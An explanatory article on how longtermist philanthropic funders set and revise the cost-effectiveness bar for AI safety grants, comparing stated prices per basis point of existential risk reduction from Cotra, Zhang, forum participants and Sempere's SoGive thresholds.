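# How longtermist funders set the cost-effectiveness bar for AI safety grants, and how the bar has moved

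## What a funding bar is and which funders have one

A funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which a grantmaker will still make a grant. Any grantmaker that turns away useful work for lack of money has one, even if it is unwritten. In AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, philanthropic funders have paid for research, training and policy work since about 2015, and applicants ask them for more than they can give. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) reports that this small grantmaker received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million in all. Many of the other 615 were presumably weak, but the fund also described projects it would take on if donors gave more, so it can reject a project simply because the money went to better ones.

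Most of these funders measure value per dollar by, roughly, how much a grant lowers the chance of existential catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the largest of them, suggests that proxy in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). The EA Forum's *Existential risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy the long-term potential of life, either through extinction or through another collapse that allows no recovery. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Linch Zhang gave a more exact definition in a question on the forum, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (2021), where a catastrophe is existential if it permanently leaves life from Earth with less than half the value it could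 otherwise have achieved. This includes futures where people survive but in a badly stunted condition.

Zhang asked how much money a basis point of this risk is worth. A basis point here is an absolute change of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of existential catastrophe this century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that probability at one in six in his book *The Precipice*, which is about 1,667 basis points. Lowering it by one basis point would take it from 16.67% to 16.66%. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so removing it entirely would be worth 1% of what a funder would pay for a full basis point. He puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, or ten basis points. The period also matters, since taking a basis point off the cumulative risk over the whole future is a much greater achievement than taking one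 off the risk per century, as the charity evaluator SoGive points out in *Thresholds 1*.

### Five grants and a budget

Suppose a fund has $10 million to spend and five applications to consider, and its staff have estimated how much each project would reduce existential risk. All the numbers are invented.

| Grant | Cost | Risk reduction (basis points) | Basis points per $1 million | Dollars per basis point | Running total |
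|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 0.05 | 0.05 | $20 million | $1 million |
| B | $2 million | 0.04 | 0.02 | $50 million | $3 million |
| C | $3 million | 0.03 | 0.01 | $100 million | $6 million |
| D | $4 million | 0.02 | 0.005 | $200 million | $10 million |
| E | $5 million | 0.01 | 0.002 | $500 million | $15 million |

The fund lowers risk the most by funding grants in order of cost-effectiveness until the money runs out. Grants A to D use up exactly the $10 million, so E gets nothing. Funding E would mean dropping, say, A and D, which gives up 0.07 basis points of risk reduction to gain 0.01. The bar is the value per dollar of the last grant funded. Here that is D, at 0.005 basis points per million dollars, or a maximum price of $200 million per basis point.

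The bar sits at D's level because of the budget and the competing applicants. If the budget shrinks to $6 million, D drops out, C becomes the last grant funded and the bar rises to C's level, $100 million per basis point. If the budget stays at $10 million but a sixth applicant arrives with a $4 million project worth 0.03 basis points, that project takes D's place and the bar rises to about $133 million per basis point, even though D hasn't changed. If a donor brings the budget up to $15 million, E also gets funded and the bar falls to $500 million per basis point.

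A funder's bar depends on how many good applications it receives and how much money it has. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund reported unusually many good applications and unusually low donations, and warned that it would have to raise its bar substantially unless more money came in. According to Asya Bergal's (2023) introduction to one of its grant reports, the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), Nuño Sempere notes that funders can be less strict about cost-effectiveness as their capital grows. He adds that a single new billionaire who paid for every plausible technical safety project would force him to revise or discard one of his thresholds.

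A commenter on *Thresholds 1* asked, more or less, why anyone needs a bar if the rule is only to start with the best and stop when the money runs out. A bar is useful in practice because applications rarely arrive all at once. A grantmaker who has to answer applicant C in March has not yet seen the applications that will come in by November. The bar is a forecast of where the cut-off will be, and it lets her decide without the full list.

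No funder has figures as neat as those in the table. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still makes little use of such numbers in this area. When the final goal is as hard to measure as a lower probability of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating, and relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and "stack ranking" (putting grants in order). Ranking is enough to set a cut-off. The fund in the table would still know to stop after D without the three middle columns, because it needs only the order and the costs. The figures in those columns become necessary when someone wants to compare one funder's bar with another's.

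A project can also meet the bar for only part of its funding. When Open Philanthropy ranked its past grants, it sometimes ranked parts of the same grant separately, since the first $1 million may do much more for an organisation than the next.

### The marginal grant and the last dollar

The marginal grant is the weakest grant a funder makes at its present budget, or the next one it would make with a little more money. In the example these are D and E, which differ noticeably in cost-effectiveness. When a funder has hundreds of small applications, the two are almost equally cost-effective.

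Donors need to know about the marginal grant because the average is misleading. Grants A to D buy 0.14 basis points for $10 million, an average of about $71 million per basis point. A donor who adds $5 million will fund E, which costs $500 million per basis point, about seven times the average. The Long-Term Future Fund had noticed that people assume their gift pays for a charity's average work, or even its best, and it published examples of its marginal grants partly to correct this. Economists call grants well above the bar inframarginal, and these may account for most of what a funder has achieved. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), many of Open Philanthropy's best grants were inframarginal: staff first had to find a founder or help build an organisation, and the resulting opportunity was far above the bar.

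A funder that can save money should also compare today's grants with those it could make later. If the fund in the example expects to turn down projects next year that are as good per dollar as C, it should save the $4 million it would spend on D and use it next year at twice the value. The right standard for spending today is therefore the value of the last dollar, meaning the least valuable dollar the funder expects ever to spend. Open Philanthropy explains the "last grant" as the one lowest in priority, whenever it comes up. In an online question-and-answer session in January 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, said she was estimating how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove.

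A funder's bar depends heavily on how far ahead the funder plans. The Long-Term Future Fund evened out its spending over months but by default did not save across years, so a bad year for donations could raise its bar almost immediately. It contrasted itself with Open Philanthropy, which tries to make the best grants over decades, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which plans over centuries. For a funder with a large endowment, one bad year matters less than its total wealth and the opportunities it expects over a long period.

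The Long-Term Future Fund would refuse a project it expected to do net harm, no matter how much money the fund had. A funder that works on several causes will usually stop funding projects in one cause well before that point, because it can spend the money on another. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. Under this approach, money should move to the areas where an extra dollar would do more good, until returns are about equal. The AI safety budget therefore partly depends on the bar, as well as helping to set it.

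### Converting between units

People state the bar in different units. Zhang's question uses dollars per basis point, while others use dollars "per world saved", meaning the cost of reducing the risk from 100% to zero. Since 100% is 10,000 basis points, the cost per world saved is 10,000 times the cost per basis point. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives an Open Philanthropy estimate in both units, $200 trillion per world saved or $20 billion per basis point. Dividing $1 million by the cost per basis point gives basis points per million dollars, which is 0.00005 at $20 billion and 0.01 for grant C, at $100 million.

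The price per world is only a rate, and nobody could buy 10,000 basis points of risk reduction at a constant price. On Ord's estimate, existential risk this century totals only about 1,667 basis points, and funders would buy the cheapest reductions first, so the price would rise.

A higher bar means that a funder will pay fewer dollars per basis point. A fund that used to pay up to $200 million for a basis point and now pays no more than $100 million has doubled its bar. If the bar is stated in basis points per million dollars instead, the figure rises with the bar, in this case from 0.005 to 0.01.

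### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures is still its largest funder, and Coefficient Giving says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion so far. The organisation funds more than a dozen causes, including AI safety, malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including $157 million to technical AI safety.

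The Long-Term Future Fund was far smaller. It ran from 2017 until its managers stepped back in 2026, as they explain in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. It specialised in early-stage projects, often by one person, and its average grant in the year to March 2023 was about $34,600. Historically, about 40% of its money came from Open Philanthropy, so the two funders' bars were never fully independent.

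The FTX Future Fund got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), it promised at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding projects it found. This reverses the five-grant example, since the standard stays fixed and the spending varies. The fund shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022, nine months after its launch. By then it had made about $100 million in grants, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

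The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In the S-Process, the algorithm behind these rounds, each evaluator ranks the projects by priority and the funder decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The rankings and the money available can produce a cut-off that nobody set in advance.

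Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund both described their budgets as longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, because most of the people our choices could affect may live long after us. AI safety now receives the largest share of such funders' money, but they also support other causes. Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget covered AI risk, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community. The Future Fund was also interested in economic growth and relations between great powers. The Long-Term Future Fund had a broad remit too, though EA Funds says the fund dealt mostly with AI risk in its last few years. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, assigns about 86% of some $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity, and reports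 an impression that earlier rounds were more mixed.

Few of the published bars are for AI safety alone. When a funder ranks proposals from several causes in one list, excellent biosecurity proposals raise the bar for AI researchers too, and the marginal grant may be outside AI. According to a reply under *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, even Cotra's figure of $20 billion per basis point, which she considered conservative, was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. She thought that money spent on AI risk went further.

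## The prices per basis point that funders and their advisers have stated

Open Philanthropy's figure of $20 billion per basis point, or $200 trillion per world saved, comes from a January 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. Cotra worked on dividing the budget between causes and did little grantmaking herself, though she later led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

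### Cotra's $20 billion floor

Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy had to decide how to divide the money between the long-term future and people and animals alive today. Its staff were confident that global health could absorb all of it, because GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, could take more than Open Philanthropy would ever have. A dollar given to GiveDirectly's recipients would do roughly 100 times as much good as a dollar given to an average American, because the recipients are about 100 times poorer.

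Staff were much less sure about existential risk, where the fields were tiny. A cause that would gain nothing from a doubled budget has a weak claim to the extra money. Cotra therefore looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single intervention that could absorb billions of dollars at a roughly constant rate of return.

She looked in biosecurity because laboratory science is expensive and already employed many researchers whom a funder could hire. AI safety work at the time was mostly thinking, which cost little, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it could find enough people to pay to do it. She chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. The first doses of a vaccine or antiviral drug took between several months and a year to arrive after a virus was discovered, and Open Philanthropy thought that heavy spending could cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money would pay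 for vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, stockpiles of those vaccines, and tools to detect and sequence a new virus on the spot.

Cotra assumed that civilisation would eventually develop these defences anyway, so philanthropy would only bring the date forward, say from 2041 to 2040. The benefit would be the part of the biological risk that the defences removed in the year gained. An example with some invented inputs shows how this leads to a price. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty this century, or about 3.3 basis points a year on average. If the new defences would remove 15% of that risk, having them a year early saves half a basis point. A $10 billion programme that achieved this would cost $20 billion per basis point.

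This conservative estimate is a lower bound on the value of Open Philanthropy's last dollar. If Open Philanthropy ran out of better ideas, it could still buy risk reduction at $20 billion per basis point, so it should refuse anything more expensive. But the estimate doesn't show that a project at $15 billion per basis point is worth funding, because the last dollar may well do far better than the lower bound. One participant in Zhang's forum thread raised this problem later that year. An upper bound would be more useful to a grantmaker, since any project that beats it is certainly worth funding.

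A floor is useful for comparing existential risk with global health, but even that comparison depends on whether future generations count. A cost of $200 trillion works out at $25,000 per life across the eight billion people alive today. Participants in the thread compared this with roughly $5,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. If only present lives matter, the pathogen programme is therefore about five times worse than the foundation, though slightly better than GiveDirectly. It is the best of the three by a wide margin only if all the people who could live later also count.

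The $20 billion is therefore not a bar for AI grants. The estimate also didn't change Open Philanthropy's near-term spending plans, because the organization was struggling to find suitable people to fund. She was also starting a second last-dollar estimate, for AI. She planned to imagine ten interventions that each took a tenth of the money, and to aim for a best guess instead of a floor.

She expected AI spending to be uneven over time, with the best opportunities coming roughly five to ten years before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). Before that period, there are fewer people to fund and later events may undo their work, and after it the field may have plenty of money from elsewhere.

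Two weeks after the interview came out, someone asked Cotra online what she would do with $10 billion of her own. She replied that there weren't yet $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to support, and that the marginal dollar was worth saving because she expected more and better ones in the medium term. On this view, an AI grant in early 2021 had to be more cost-effective than saving the money for later.

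### Zhang's schedule of November 2021

When Zhang asked his question, he worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation rather than a funder, which needed such a price to decide which risks were worth studying. He told people to assume that the money came from a sympathetic funder with plenty of cash, such as Open Philanthropy. His own answer, dated 27 November 2021, was a schedule of prices in 2021 dollars.

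He was comfortable funding a project at about $100 million per basis point if more research was unlikely to change the estimate of its effect much. At about $300 million, he leaned towards funding if the project couldn't wait, and otherwise wanted more research first. At about $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding. He still thought projects at that price deserved research and some seed money, partly because the effective altruism movement might become rich enough to afford them. Simple, clear-cut projects might also attract governments or billionaires with no ties to the movement.

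Zhang would refuse to fund projects that cost far more than $10 billion per basis point, and he was doubtful even about paying for deep research into them unless the project was exceptionally large or clear. His example of an exception was a guaranteed solution to AI risk for $100 trillion, which works out at $100 billion per basis point if AI carries a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe this century, as Ord estimates. Zhang thought researchers should lay the foundations of such a plan but that the movement shouldn't pay for the plan itself.

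Urgency matters in the schedule because a funder can reasonably pay more for a project that would be lost permanently if it weren't funded now. If a project can wait, the funder can instead fund it next year with better information.

Another participant asked where the numbers came from. Zhang had started with a real project, which he declined to name. Over a few years, opinion had shifted from rejecting it to funding it, and as far as he knew no important new evidence or argument explained the change. If the project looked the same as before, the bar must have dropped below it, and the project's cost per basis point shows roughly where the bar was. Similarly, if the fund in the five-grant example rejected grant D one year and accepted it the next, an observer could conclude that the fund's maximum price had risen past $200 million.

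This gave him the $100 million price. He reached the higher prices by making two corrections. First, he suspected that he had overrated the project, since the projects that look best tend to be the ones whose estimates are too high. Grantmakers probably had a lower estimate of the risk it removed, in which case they had accepted a higher price than he had calculated. Second, he expected the field to receive more money than the funders' behaviour implied, which would let it pay more for each basis point.

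A friend of Zhang's divided all the money available to effective altruism by the remaining existential risk, then adjusted for marginal work achieving less than average work. The results were similar to Zhang's or slightly lower. Dividing $50 billion, the top of the range mentioned in the thread, by Ord's 1,667 basis points gives $30 million per basis point before the adjustment. If marginal work is a third as effective as average work, the price rises to $90 million. Zhang also reported that a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund had given him similar numbers in an informal conversation.

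This agreement is weak evidence, because the people involved belonged to one small community and may have influenced each other. Outsiders also cannot check a price based on a secret project. A funder can change its mind about a project without moving its bar, for instance after hiring someone who can supervise the work.

Another participant asked whether the same rate applied to very small projects, such as 0.001 basis points for $100,000. Zhang said it did, but he doubted that anyone could robustly estimate such a small effect. He added that finding and assessing the project would take a lot of time relative to its budget. The most concrete case he could think of was a $100,000 project that removed a tenth of the asteroid risk, had almost no downside and needed little supervision.

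A price per basis point is hard to apply to AI safety grants because many of them are small. At $100 million per basis point, the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $34,600 would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 29 million. A grantmaker would probably struggle to tell such a grant from one that did half as much.

On 21 September 2022 Zhang added a warning to his answer that the estimates between $100 million and $1 billion were off the cuff and far from robust, and that there were good arguments for going higher or lower. He didn't think it was crazy for people with little time to rely on them, but he worried that others would base large decisions or a secondary literature on them, and that people would then mistake repetition for confirmation. By then he suspected that reducing risk was more expensive than his estimates implied. He also thought that overspending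 on marginal projects did more damage than underspending, which is a reason to keep the maximum price low.

In another forum discussion, a commenter objected that a post had presented $100 million per basis point as an estimate of what it costs to reduce existential risk, when Zhang had proposed it as a price worth paying. Zhang's higher prices also depended on his optimism about future funding, and FTX collapsed less than two months after the warning.

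### Other answers in the thread

One participant, apparently Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a gut estimate of about $1 billion per basis point. The identification rests on someone else's remark in the thread that Habryka's number differed from Zhang's by a factor of three to ten, which fits the gap between $1 billion and Zhang's $100 million to $300 million. Habryka thought the right figure might be even higher on the margin, because the movement seemed to have plenty of money and was shorter of other things. He considered the projects it was funding definitely more cost-effective than $1 billion per basis point, but saw very little hope of expanding them drastically without losing that advantage. Zhang leaned against funding at $1 billion per basis point. Both men expected further money to buy less than current grants did, and Habryka seems to have expected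 a steeper drop.

Another participant started at $50 million per basis point for well-directed money, meaning money spent on AI alignment research, AI governance research and efforts to bring more people into the field. They raised this to $100 million for longtermist funding in general, because not all of it is so well directed. They then applied a reversal test, asking whether they would take $100 million away from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, or from the organisations it supports, in exchange for one basis point. Their answer was a firm no, which implied that $100 million was worth more than a basis point. They settled on about $25 million for well-directed money and $50 million for longtermist funding in general, and suspected that others had also started too high by asking only what price they felt comfortable with.

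The test corrects for a real bias, but the result depends on where the money comes from. Zhang replied that he would feel much better about taking it from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from existing organisations. If organisations lost $100 million, they would have to dismiss staff and stop projects, many of them well above the bar. If the money came from a reserve that will last for decades, the funder would lose only the weakest grants it would ever have made, which is the relevant loss for setting a bar.

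A third participant asked how much existential risk over the next 100 years would rise if effective altruism lost part of its money, assuming for simplicity that it had $50 billion. The answers were personal guesses, and the last column below is calculated from them.

| Total money lost | Existential risk | Price per basis point of the latest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | – |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
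| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

The first $2 billion lost would have gone to the weakest grants, so losing it adds only 13 basis points of risk, or one basis point per $154 million. The participant took $154 million as the most funders should pay per basis point, and suspected that most of what longtermist funders were supporting at the time cost less. Each further loss cuts into more valuable work, so on these guesses a movement with $30 billion less would have a maximum price nearer $60 million, which is a much higher bar. The guesses are no more reliable than anyone else's, but the answer illustrates why the maximum price should fall when funders have less money.

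The participant warned that the method behind the next calculation was wrong. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had said he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. The participant assumed that the global health fund was as good as GiveWell's top charities, which could do as much good as saving a young child's life for $4,250. If extinction would kill eight billion people, reducing the risk by one basis point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives through global health would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by Todd's 10 to 100 gives between $34 million and $340 million per basis point.

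The participant counted only people who would otherwise die in an extinction event this century. If Todd's 10 to 100 also included the value of future generations, or of preventing catastrophes short of extinction, the fund was removing less extinction risk per dollar than the calculation assumes, and a basis point costs more. Todd was comparing two funds in general terms, so the resulting range mostly restates his enthusiasm as a price per basis point.

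Some participants based their prices on the value of the lives saved and ignored how much money funders had. One multiplied 700,000 lives (a basis point of seven billion people) by $5,000 each and got $3.5 billion, even for someone not much concerned with future people. Another included future years at various discount rates and got $70 billion, $333 billion and, for a planner who gives the future almost its full weight, $100 trillion. This second participant called those figures more of an upper bound, with no practical effect, because a basis point can probably be bought for much less. Zhang agreed with the reasoning behind the $3.5 billion but noted that longtermist funders had substantially less money than it implied.

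### The stated prices side by side

The table sets out every price from the interview and the thread.

| Price per basis point | Who stated it | In what capacity | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Cotra, in the 80,000 Hours interview, January 2021 | Funder's researcher, describing the institution's estimate | Floor for the last dollar, from pathogen research; not AI |
| $100 million: fund; $300 million: lean towards if urgent; $1 billion: lean against; far above $10 billion: refuse | Zhang, November 2021 | Outside researcher, speaking personally | What a funder like Open Philanthropy should pay |
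| Similar to Zhang's | Unnamed grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund | Funder's staff, speaking informally | The same |
| Similar to Zhang's or slightly lower | Zhang's friend | Personal; role not stated | Available money divided by remaining risk |
| About $1 billion | Apparently Habryka, of the Long-Term Future Fund | Funder's staff, speaking personally | What it is reasonable to pay on top of current grants |
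| $25 million, or $50 million for longtermist funding in general | Participant in the thread | Outsider | Reversal test; the well-directed money goes to AI |
| $154 million | Participant in the thread | Outsider | Effect of losing $2 billion out of $50 billion |
| $34 million to $340 million | Participant in the thread, using Todd's comparison | Outsider | Long-Term Future Fund against global health |
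| $3.5 billion | Participant in the thread | Outsider | Value of present lives |
| $70 billion to $100 trillion | Participant in the thread | Outsider | Value of present and future lives |

Only Cotra was describing an institution's work, and her figure excludes AI. The two people from the Long-Term Future Fund were giving their own views, and nothing in the thread suggests that the fund used either number to decide on applications.

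Readers can judge these prices by what they imply about a whole budget. If a funder has $50 billion and its last dollar buys risk reduction at $100 million per basis point, the whole budget must lower existential risk by at least 500 basis points, or five percentage points, because the earlier dollars buy more reduction than the last. At $25 million per basis point, the reduction would have to be at least 20 percentage points, which is more than Ord's estimate of all the existential risk this century. The minimum falls to 0.5 percentage points at $1 billion per basis point and to 0.025 at Cotra's $20 billion.

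A price of $25 million per basis point is therefore hard to believe for the last dollar of a $50 billion fortune, though it could be right for the next few well-chosen AI grants. The choice between $100 million and $1 billion depends on whether $50 billion of philanthropy can reduce the risk by several percentage points or only by a fraction of one, and the people in the thread had little more than intuition to go on.

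## What a price per basis point means and how to derive one

The prices in Zhang's thread ran from $25 million to more than $70 billion per basis point, and much of that spread arose because people were answering different questions. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* separates three of them: how much averting a catastrophe is worth, what price would match the best global health charities, and what a funder with a limited budget should pay. Sempere wrote the piece for SoGive a few years ago but only posted it on the EA Forum in July 2026. He suspects that people have confused these questions and overvalued longtermist projects as a result. His own answer in the thread was the highest, and it was one of those that started from global health.

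### Trillions, billions or millions

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, lowering its probability by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Sempere values a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more, because someone with no cheaper way to gain a year might well pay that much. If the average person has 40 years left, those lives amount to 32 million years, which makes the basis point worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. A government could use a figure like this to decide whether preventing catastrophes is worth funding at all.

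A donor choosing between existential risk and global health needs a different figure, about $4 billion per basis point. At about $5,000 per life, that is what the best health charities would need to save 800,000 people, or 0.01% of the world's population. A project that lowers existential risk for less than that per basis point would save more expected lives per dollar, even counting only people alive now.

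Rethink Priorities, where Zhang worked, has set a harder test. It calculated that a project must remove more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or cost less than about $667 million per basis point, to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. The calculation counts only people who will live over the next 120 to 180 years. It uses a factor of ten because the estimates are too rough to separate projects that are closer together. Matching the foundation would take about 0.15 basis points per billion dollars, or $6.7 billion per basis point, which is not far from the simple estimate of $4 billion.

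The global health price rises very quickly once you count later generations. SoGive estimated it for a range of possible futures, with results from £4 billion to £2.5 × 10^55 per basis point. The top figure far exceeds all the money in the world, which SoGive estimates at between £10^13 and £10^14.

What a funder should pay per basis point depends on what else its money can buy, so these figures can't settle the price. A funder with $10 billion that paid $4 billion per basis point would run out of money after 2.5 basis points, while Ord's estimate of the total risk is about 1,667 basis points. If other projects lower the risk for $20 million per basis point, the same money could buy 500. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would probably pay $6,000 if he had to,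 but excellent headphones cost less than $500.

The five invented grants from earlier show why a global health price can't serve as a bar among AI safety grants. Even grant E, the worst of them, costs $500 million per basis point, so a fund that approved everything below the global health price of $4 billion would approve all five. But the five applications total $15 million, and the fund has only $10 million. The global health price shows that all five are better than bed nets, but it doesn't help the fund choose among them.

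In its first attempt at a bar, SoGive tentatively proposed £750 million, or about $1 billion, as the most a good longtermist project should cost per basis point. This was the median of the prices people had given on the forum. But some of those people had calculated what lives are worth and others had asked what a funder can afford, so the median isn't an estimate of either.

A hypothetical AI project illustrates the gap between the two tests. Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which simulates charitable projects thousands of times with different assumptions, and supplied default settings for a "megaproject" on AI misalignment. According to Sempere, the defaults amount to a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. He mistakenly converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis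 points, so the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The model measures effects as proportional cuts in yearly risk, and if the 0.6% is also proportional, the price is even higher.

At the corrected price, the megaproject removes 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars, which easily meets the test of being ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. But it costs five to twelve times as much per basis point as Sempere's median estimate for ordinary technical AI safety research. A funder should therefore choose it over bed nets but turn it down when choosing among AI projects. The example is not evidence about real AI projects. The model gives the megaproject a 97.3% chance of having no effect, and the model's developers asked users to take all the default assumptions lightly.

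### Sempere's minimum price

Sempere derives two limits on what a funder should pay, and a benchmark between them. He calls the lower limit the minimum willingness to pay. It assumes that it would be a good outcome if the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and eliminated the risk. Dividing that money by the risk eliminated gives the average price they would have paid per basis point.

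He estimates the available capital at $3 billion to $15 billion. Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion when he wrote, but not all of it was meant for existential risk, and other funders might add more. He puts the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The midpoints are $9 billion and 18.5%, or 1,850 basis points, which gives about $4.9 million per basis point. His simulation, which draws many values from both ranges, gives a mean of $5.4 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

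A funder should be willing to pay at least this much because a lower maximum price would leave money unspent. Suppose funders with $9 billion refused to pay more than $3 million per basis point. To spend everything, they would have to buy at least 3,000 basis points, but only 1,850 exist. They could use the leftover money to fund more expensive projects. So on these inputs the right maximum can't be lower than $4.9 million per basis point, and any project that costs less than that should get funding. The same reasoning made $25 million per basis point look implausible as the price paid with the last dollar of a $50 billion fortune.

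In practice, very few projects could show that they meet this standard. The argument also depends on the funders having no better use for the money. If they became rich enough to remove all the risk they could and still have plenty left, Sempere would drop the threshold.

### A benchmark from technical AI safety research

Most decisions fall above the minimum price, and for those a funder needs to know what else its money could do. GiveWell compares health charities with GiveDirectly for this reason. Sempere looked for a similar benchmark in existential risk and chose technical AI safety research, such as work by talented doctoral students in MATS, a selective programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He first considered the Long-Term Future Fund, but found it too variable and too dependent on its level of funding.

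Sempere estimates what the whole AI safety community has cost so far and divides that by the risk it has removed. He assumes 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked in the field for three to seven years on average. He guesses that together they have lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points. For example, 1,700 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $850 million. If they removed 30 basis points of risk, each basis point cost about $28 million. His simulation gives a median of $26.7 million per basis point and a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

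Sempere prefers to start from the whole community because its effect is large enough to reason about. Starting from one researcher would mean multiplying the chance that their agenda is sound by the chance that it prevents a catastrophe that nobody else would have prevented, which would give a number too small to grasp intuitively.

SoGive added an editor's note doubting all four inputs. It suspected that the community might have removed more risk than Sempere assumed, and that it might have fewer people, higher costs per person and much shorter careers. The higher cost per person would raise the price per basis point, and the other three corrections would lower it. As an invented example with changes in those directions, 1,000 people at $200,000 a year for two years would cost $400 million. If they removed 60 basis points, the benchmark would fall to $6.7 million per basis point, almost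 as low as the minimum price.

A more basic weakness is that the model averages over everything the community has done, while a bar depends on the cost-effectiveness of the next grant. Funders probably supported the most promising researchers and ideas first, so the next grant is likely to achieve less per dollar. Sempere partly answers this by arguing that MATS selects unusually able people and is probably at least as cost-effective as the average, which may offset the decline.

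The community may also have done harm. Sempere notes that people from the rationality community, a movement that overlaps with AI safety, had a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. His model counts only the benefits. He suggests a few ways funders could respond, such as funding only work that seems hard to misuse, like interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), or accepting that some grants will backfire. He also suggests that drawing attention to AI may have been harmful once but no longer matters, because everyone is already paying attention.

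### The most that humanity could spend

Sempere bases his upper limit on an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces existential risk from 100% to zero. If 32 million people worked for 16 years at $63,000 a year, the project would cost about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. This is close to the median of his simulation, which ranges from $400 million to $23 billion.

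Sempere concedes that a limit on what humanity can spend doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, because a small group might care far more about the future than governments do and be willing to pay more. But if a project costs more per basis point than the limit, its approach couldn't remove the whole risk even if all of humanity worked on it. He takes that as a warning that the project is grossly inefficient, or that someone is asking the donor to pay for a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit.

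The $3 billion figure holds only if the project starts from a risk of 100%. If the risk is 25%, the same $32 trillion buys only 2,500 basis points, at almost $13 billion each, so the upper limit is looser than it appears. A donor who counts only people alive today has a reason to stop at about $4 billion per basis point, because above that price the money would do more good if spent on bed nets.

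### Why the mean price is thousands of times the median

The simulation's mean price for technical AI safety research is $93.8 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median of $26.7 million. The mean is so much higher because each draw divides the cost by the risk reduction, which gives an enormous price when the reduction is close to zero. A handful of such draws can dominate the mean.

Suppose $1 billion of research is equally likely to remove 50 basis points, 20 basis points or a thousandth of a basis point. The expected reduction is 23.3 basis points, or one for every $43 million. Averaging the prices for the three outcomes, which are $20 million, $50 million and $1 trillion per basis point, instead gives about $333 billion and makes the research look like a terrible investment. If the worst outcome were exactly zero, the mean price would be infinite, even though the expected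 reduction would barely change.

Expected basis points per dollar is a better average than expected dollars per basis point, because a funder knows how much it is spending but is unsure what that will achieve. It can add up the expected reductions from its grants to get the expected reduction from its whole budget, but it can't add up prices this way. The measure also works for grants that may backfire. A grant with a 60% chance of removing 20 basis points and a 40% chance of adding 10 removes 8 in expectation. The bad outcome would have a negative price, and averaging that with the price of the good outcome would be meaningless.

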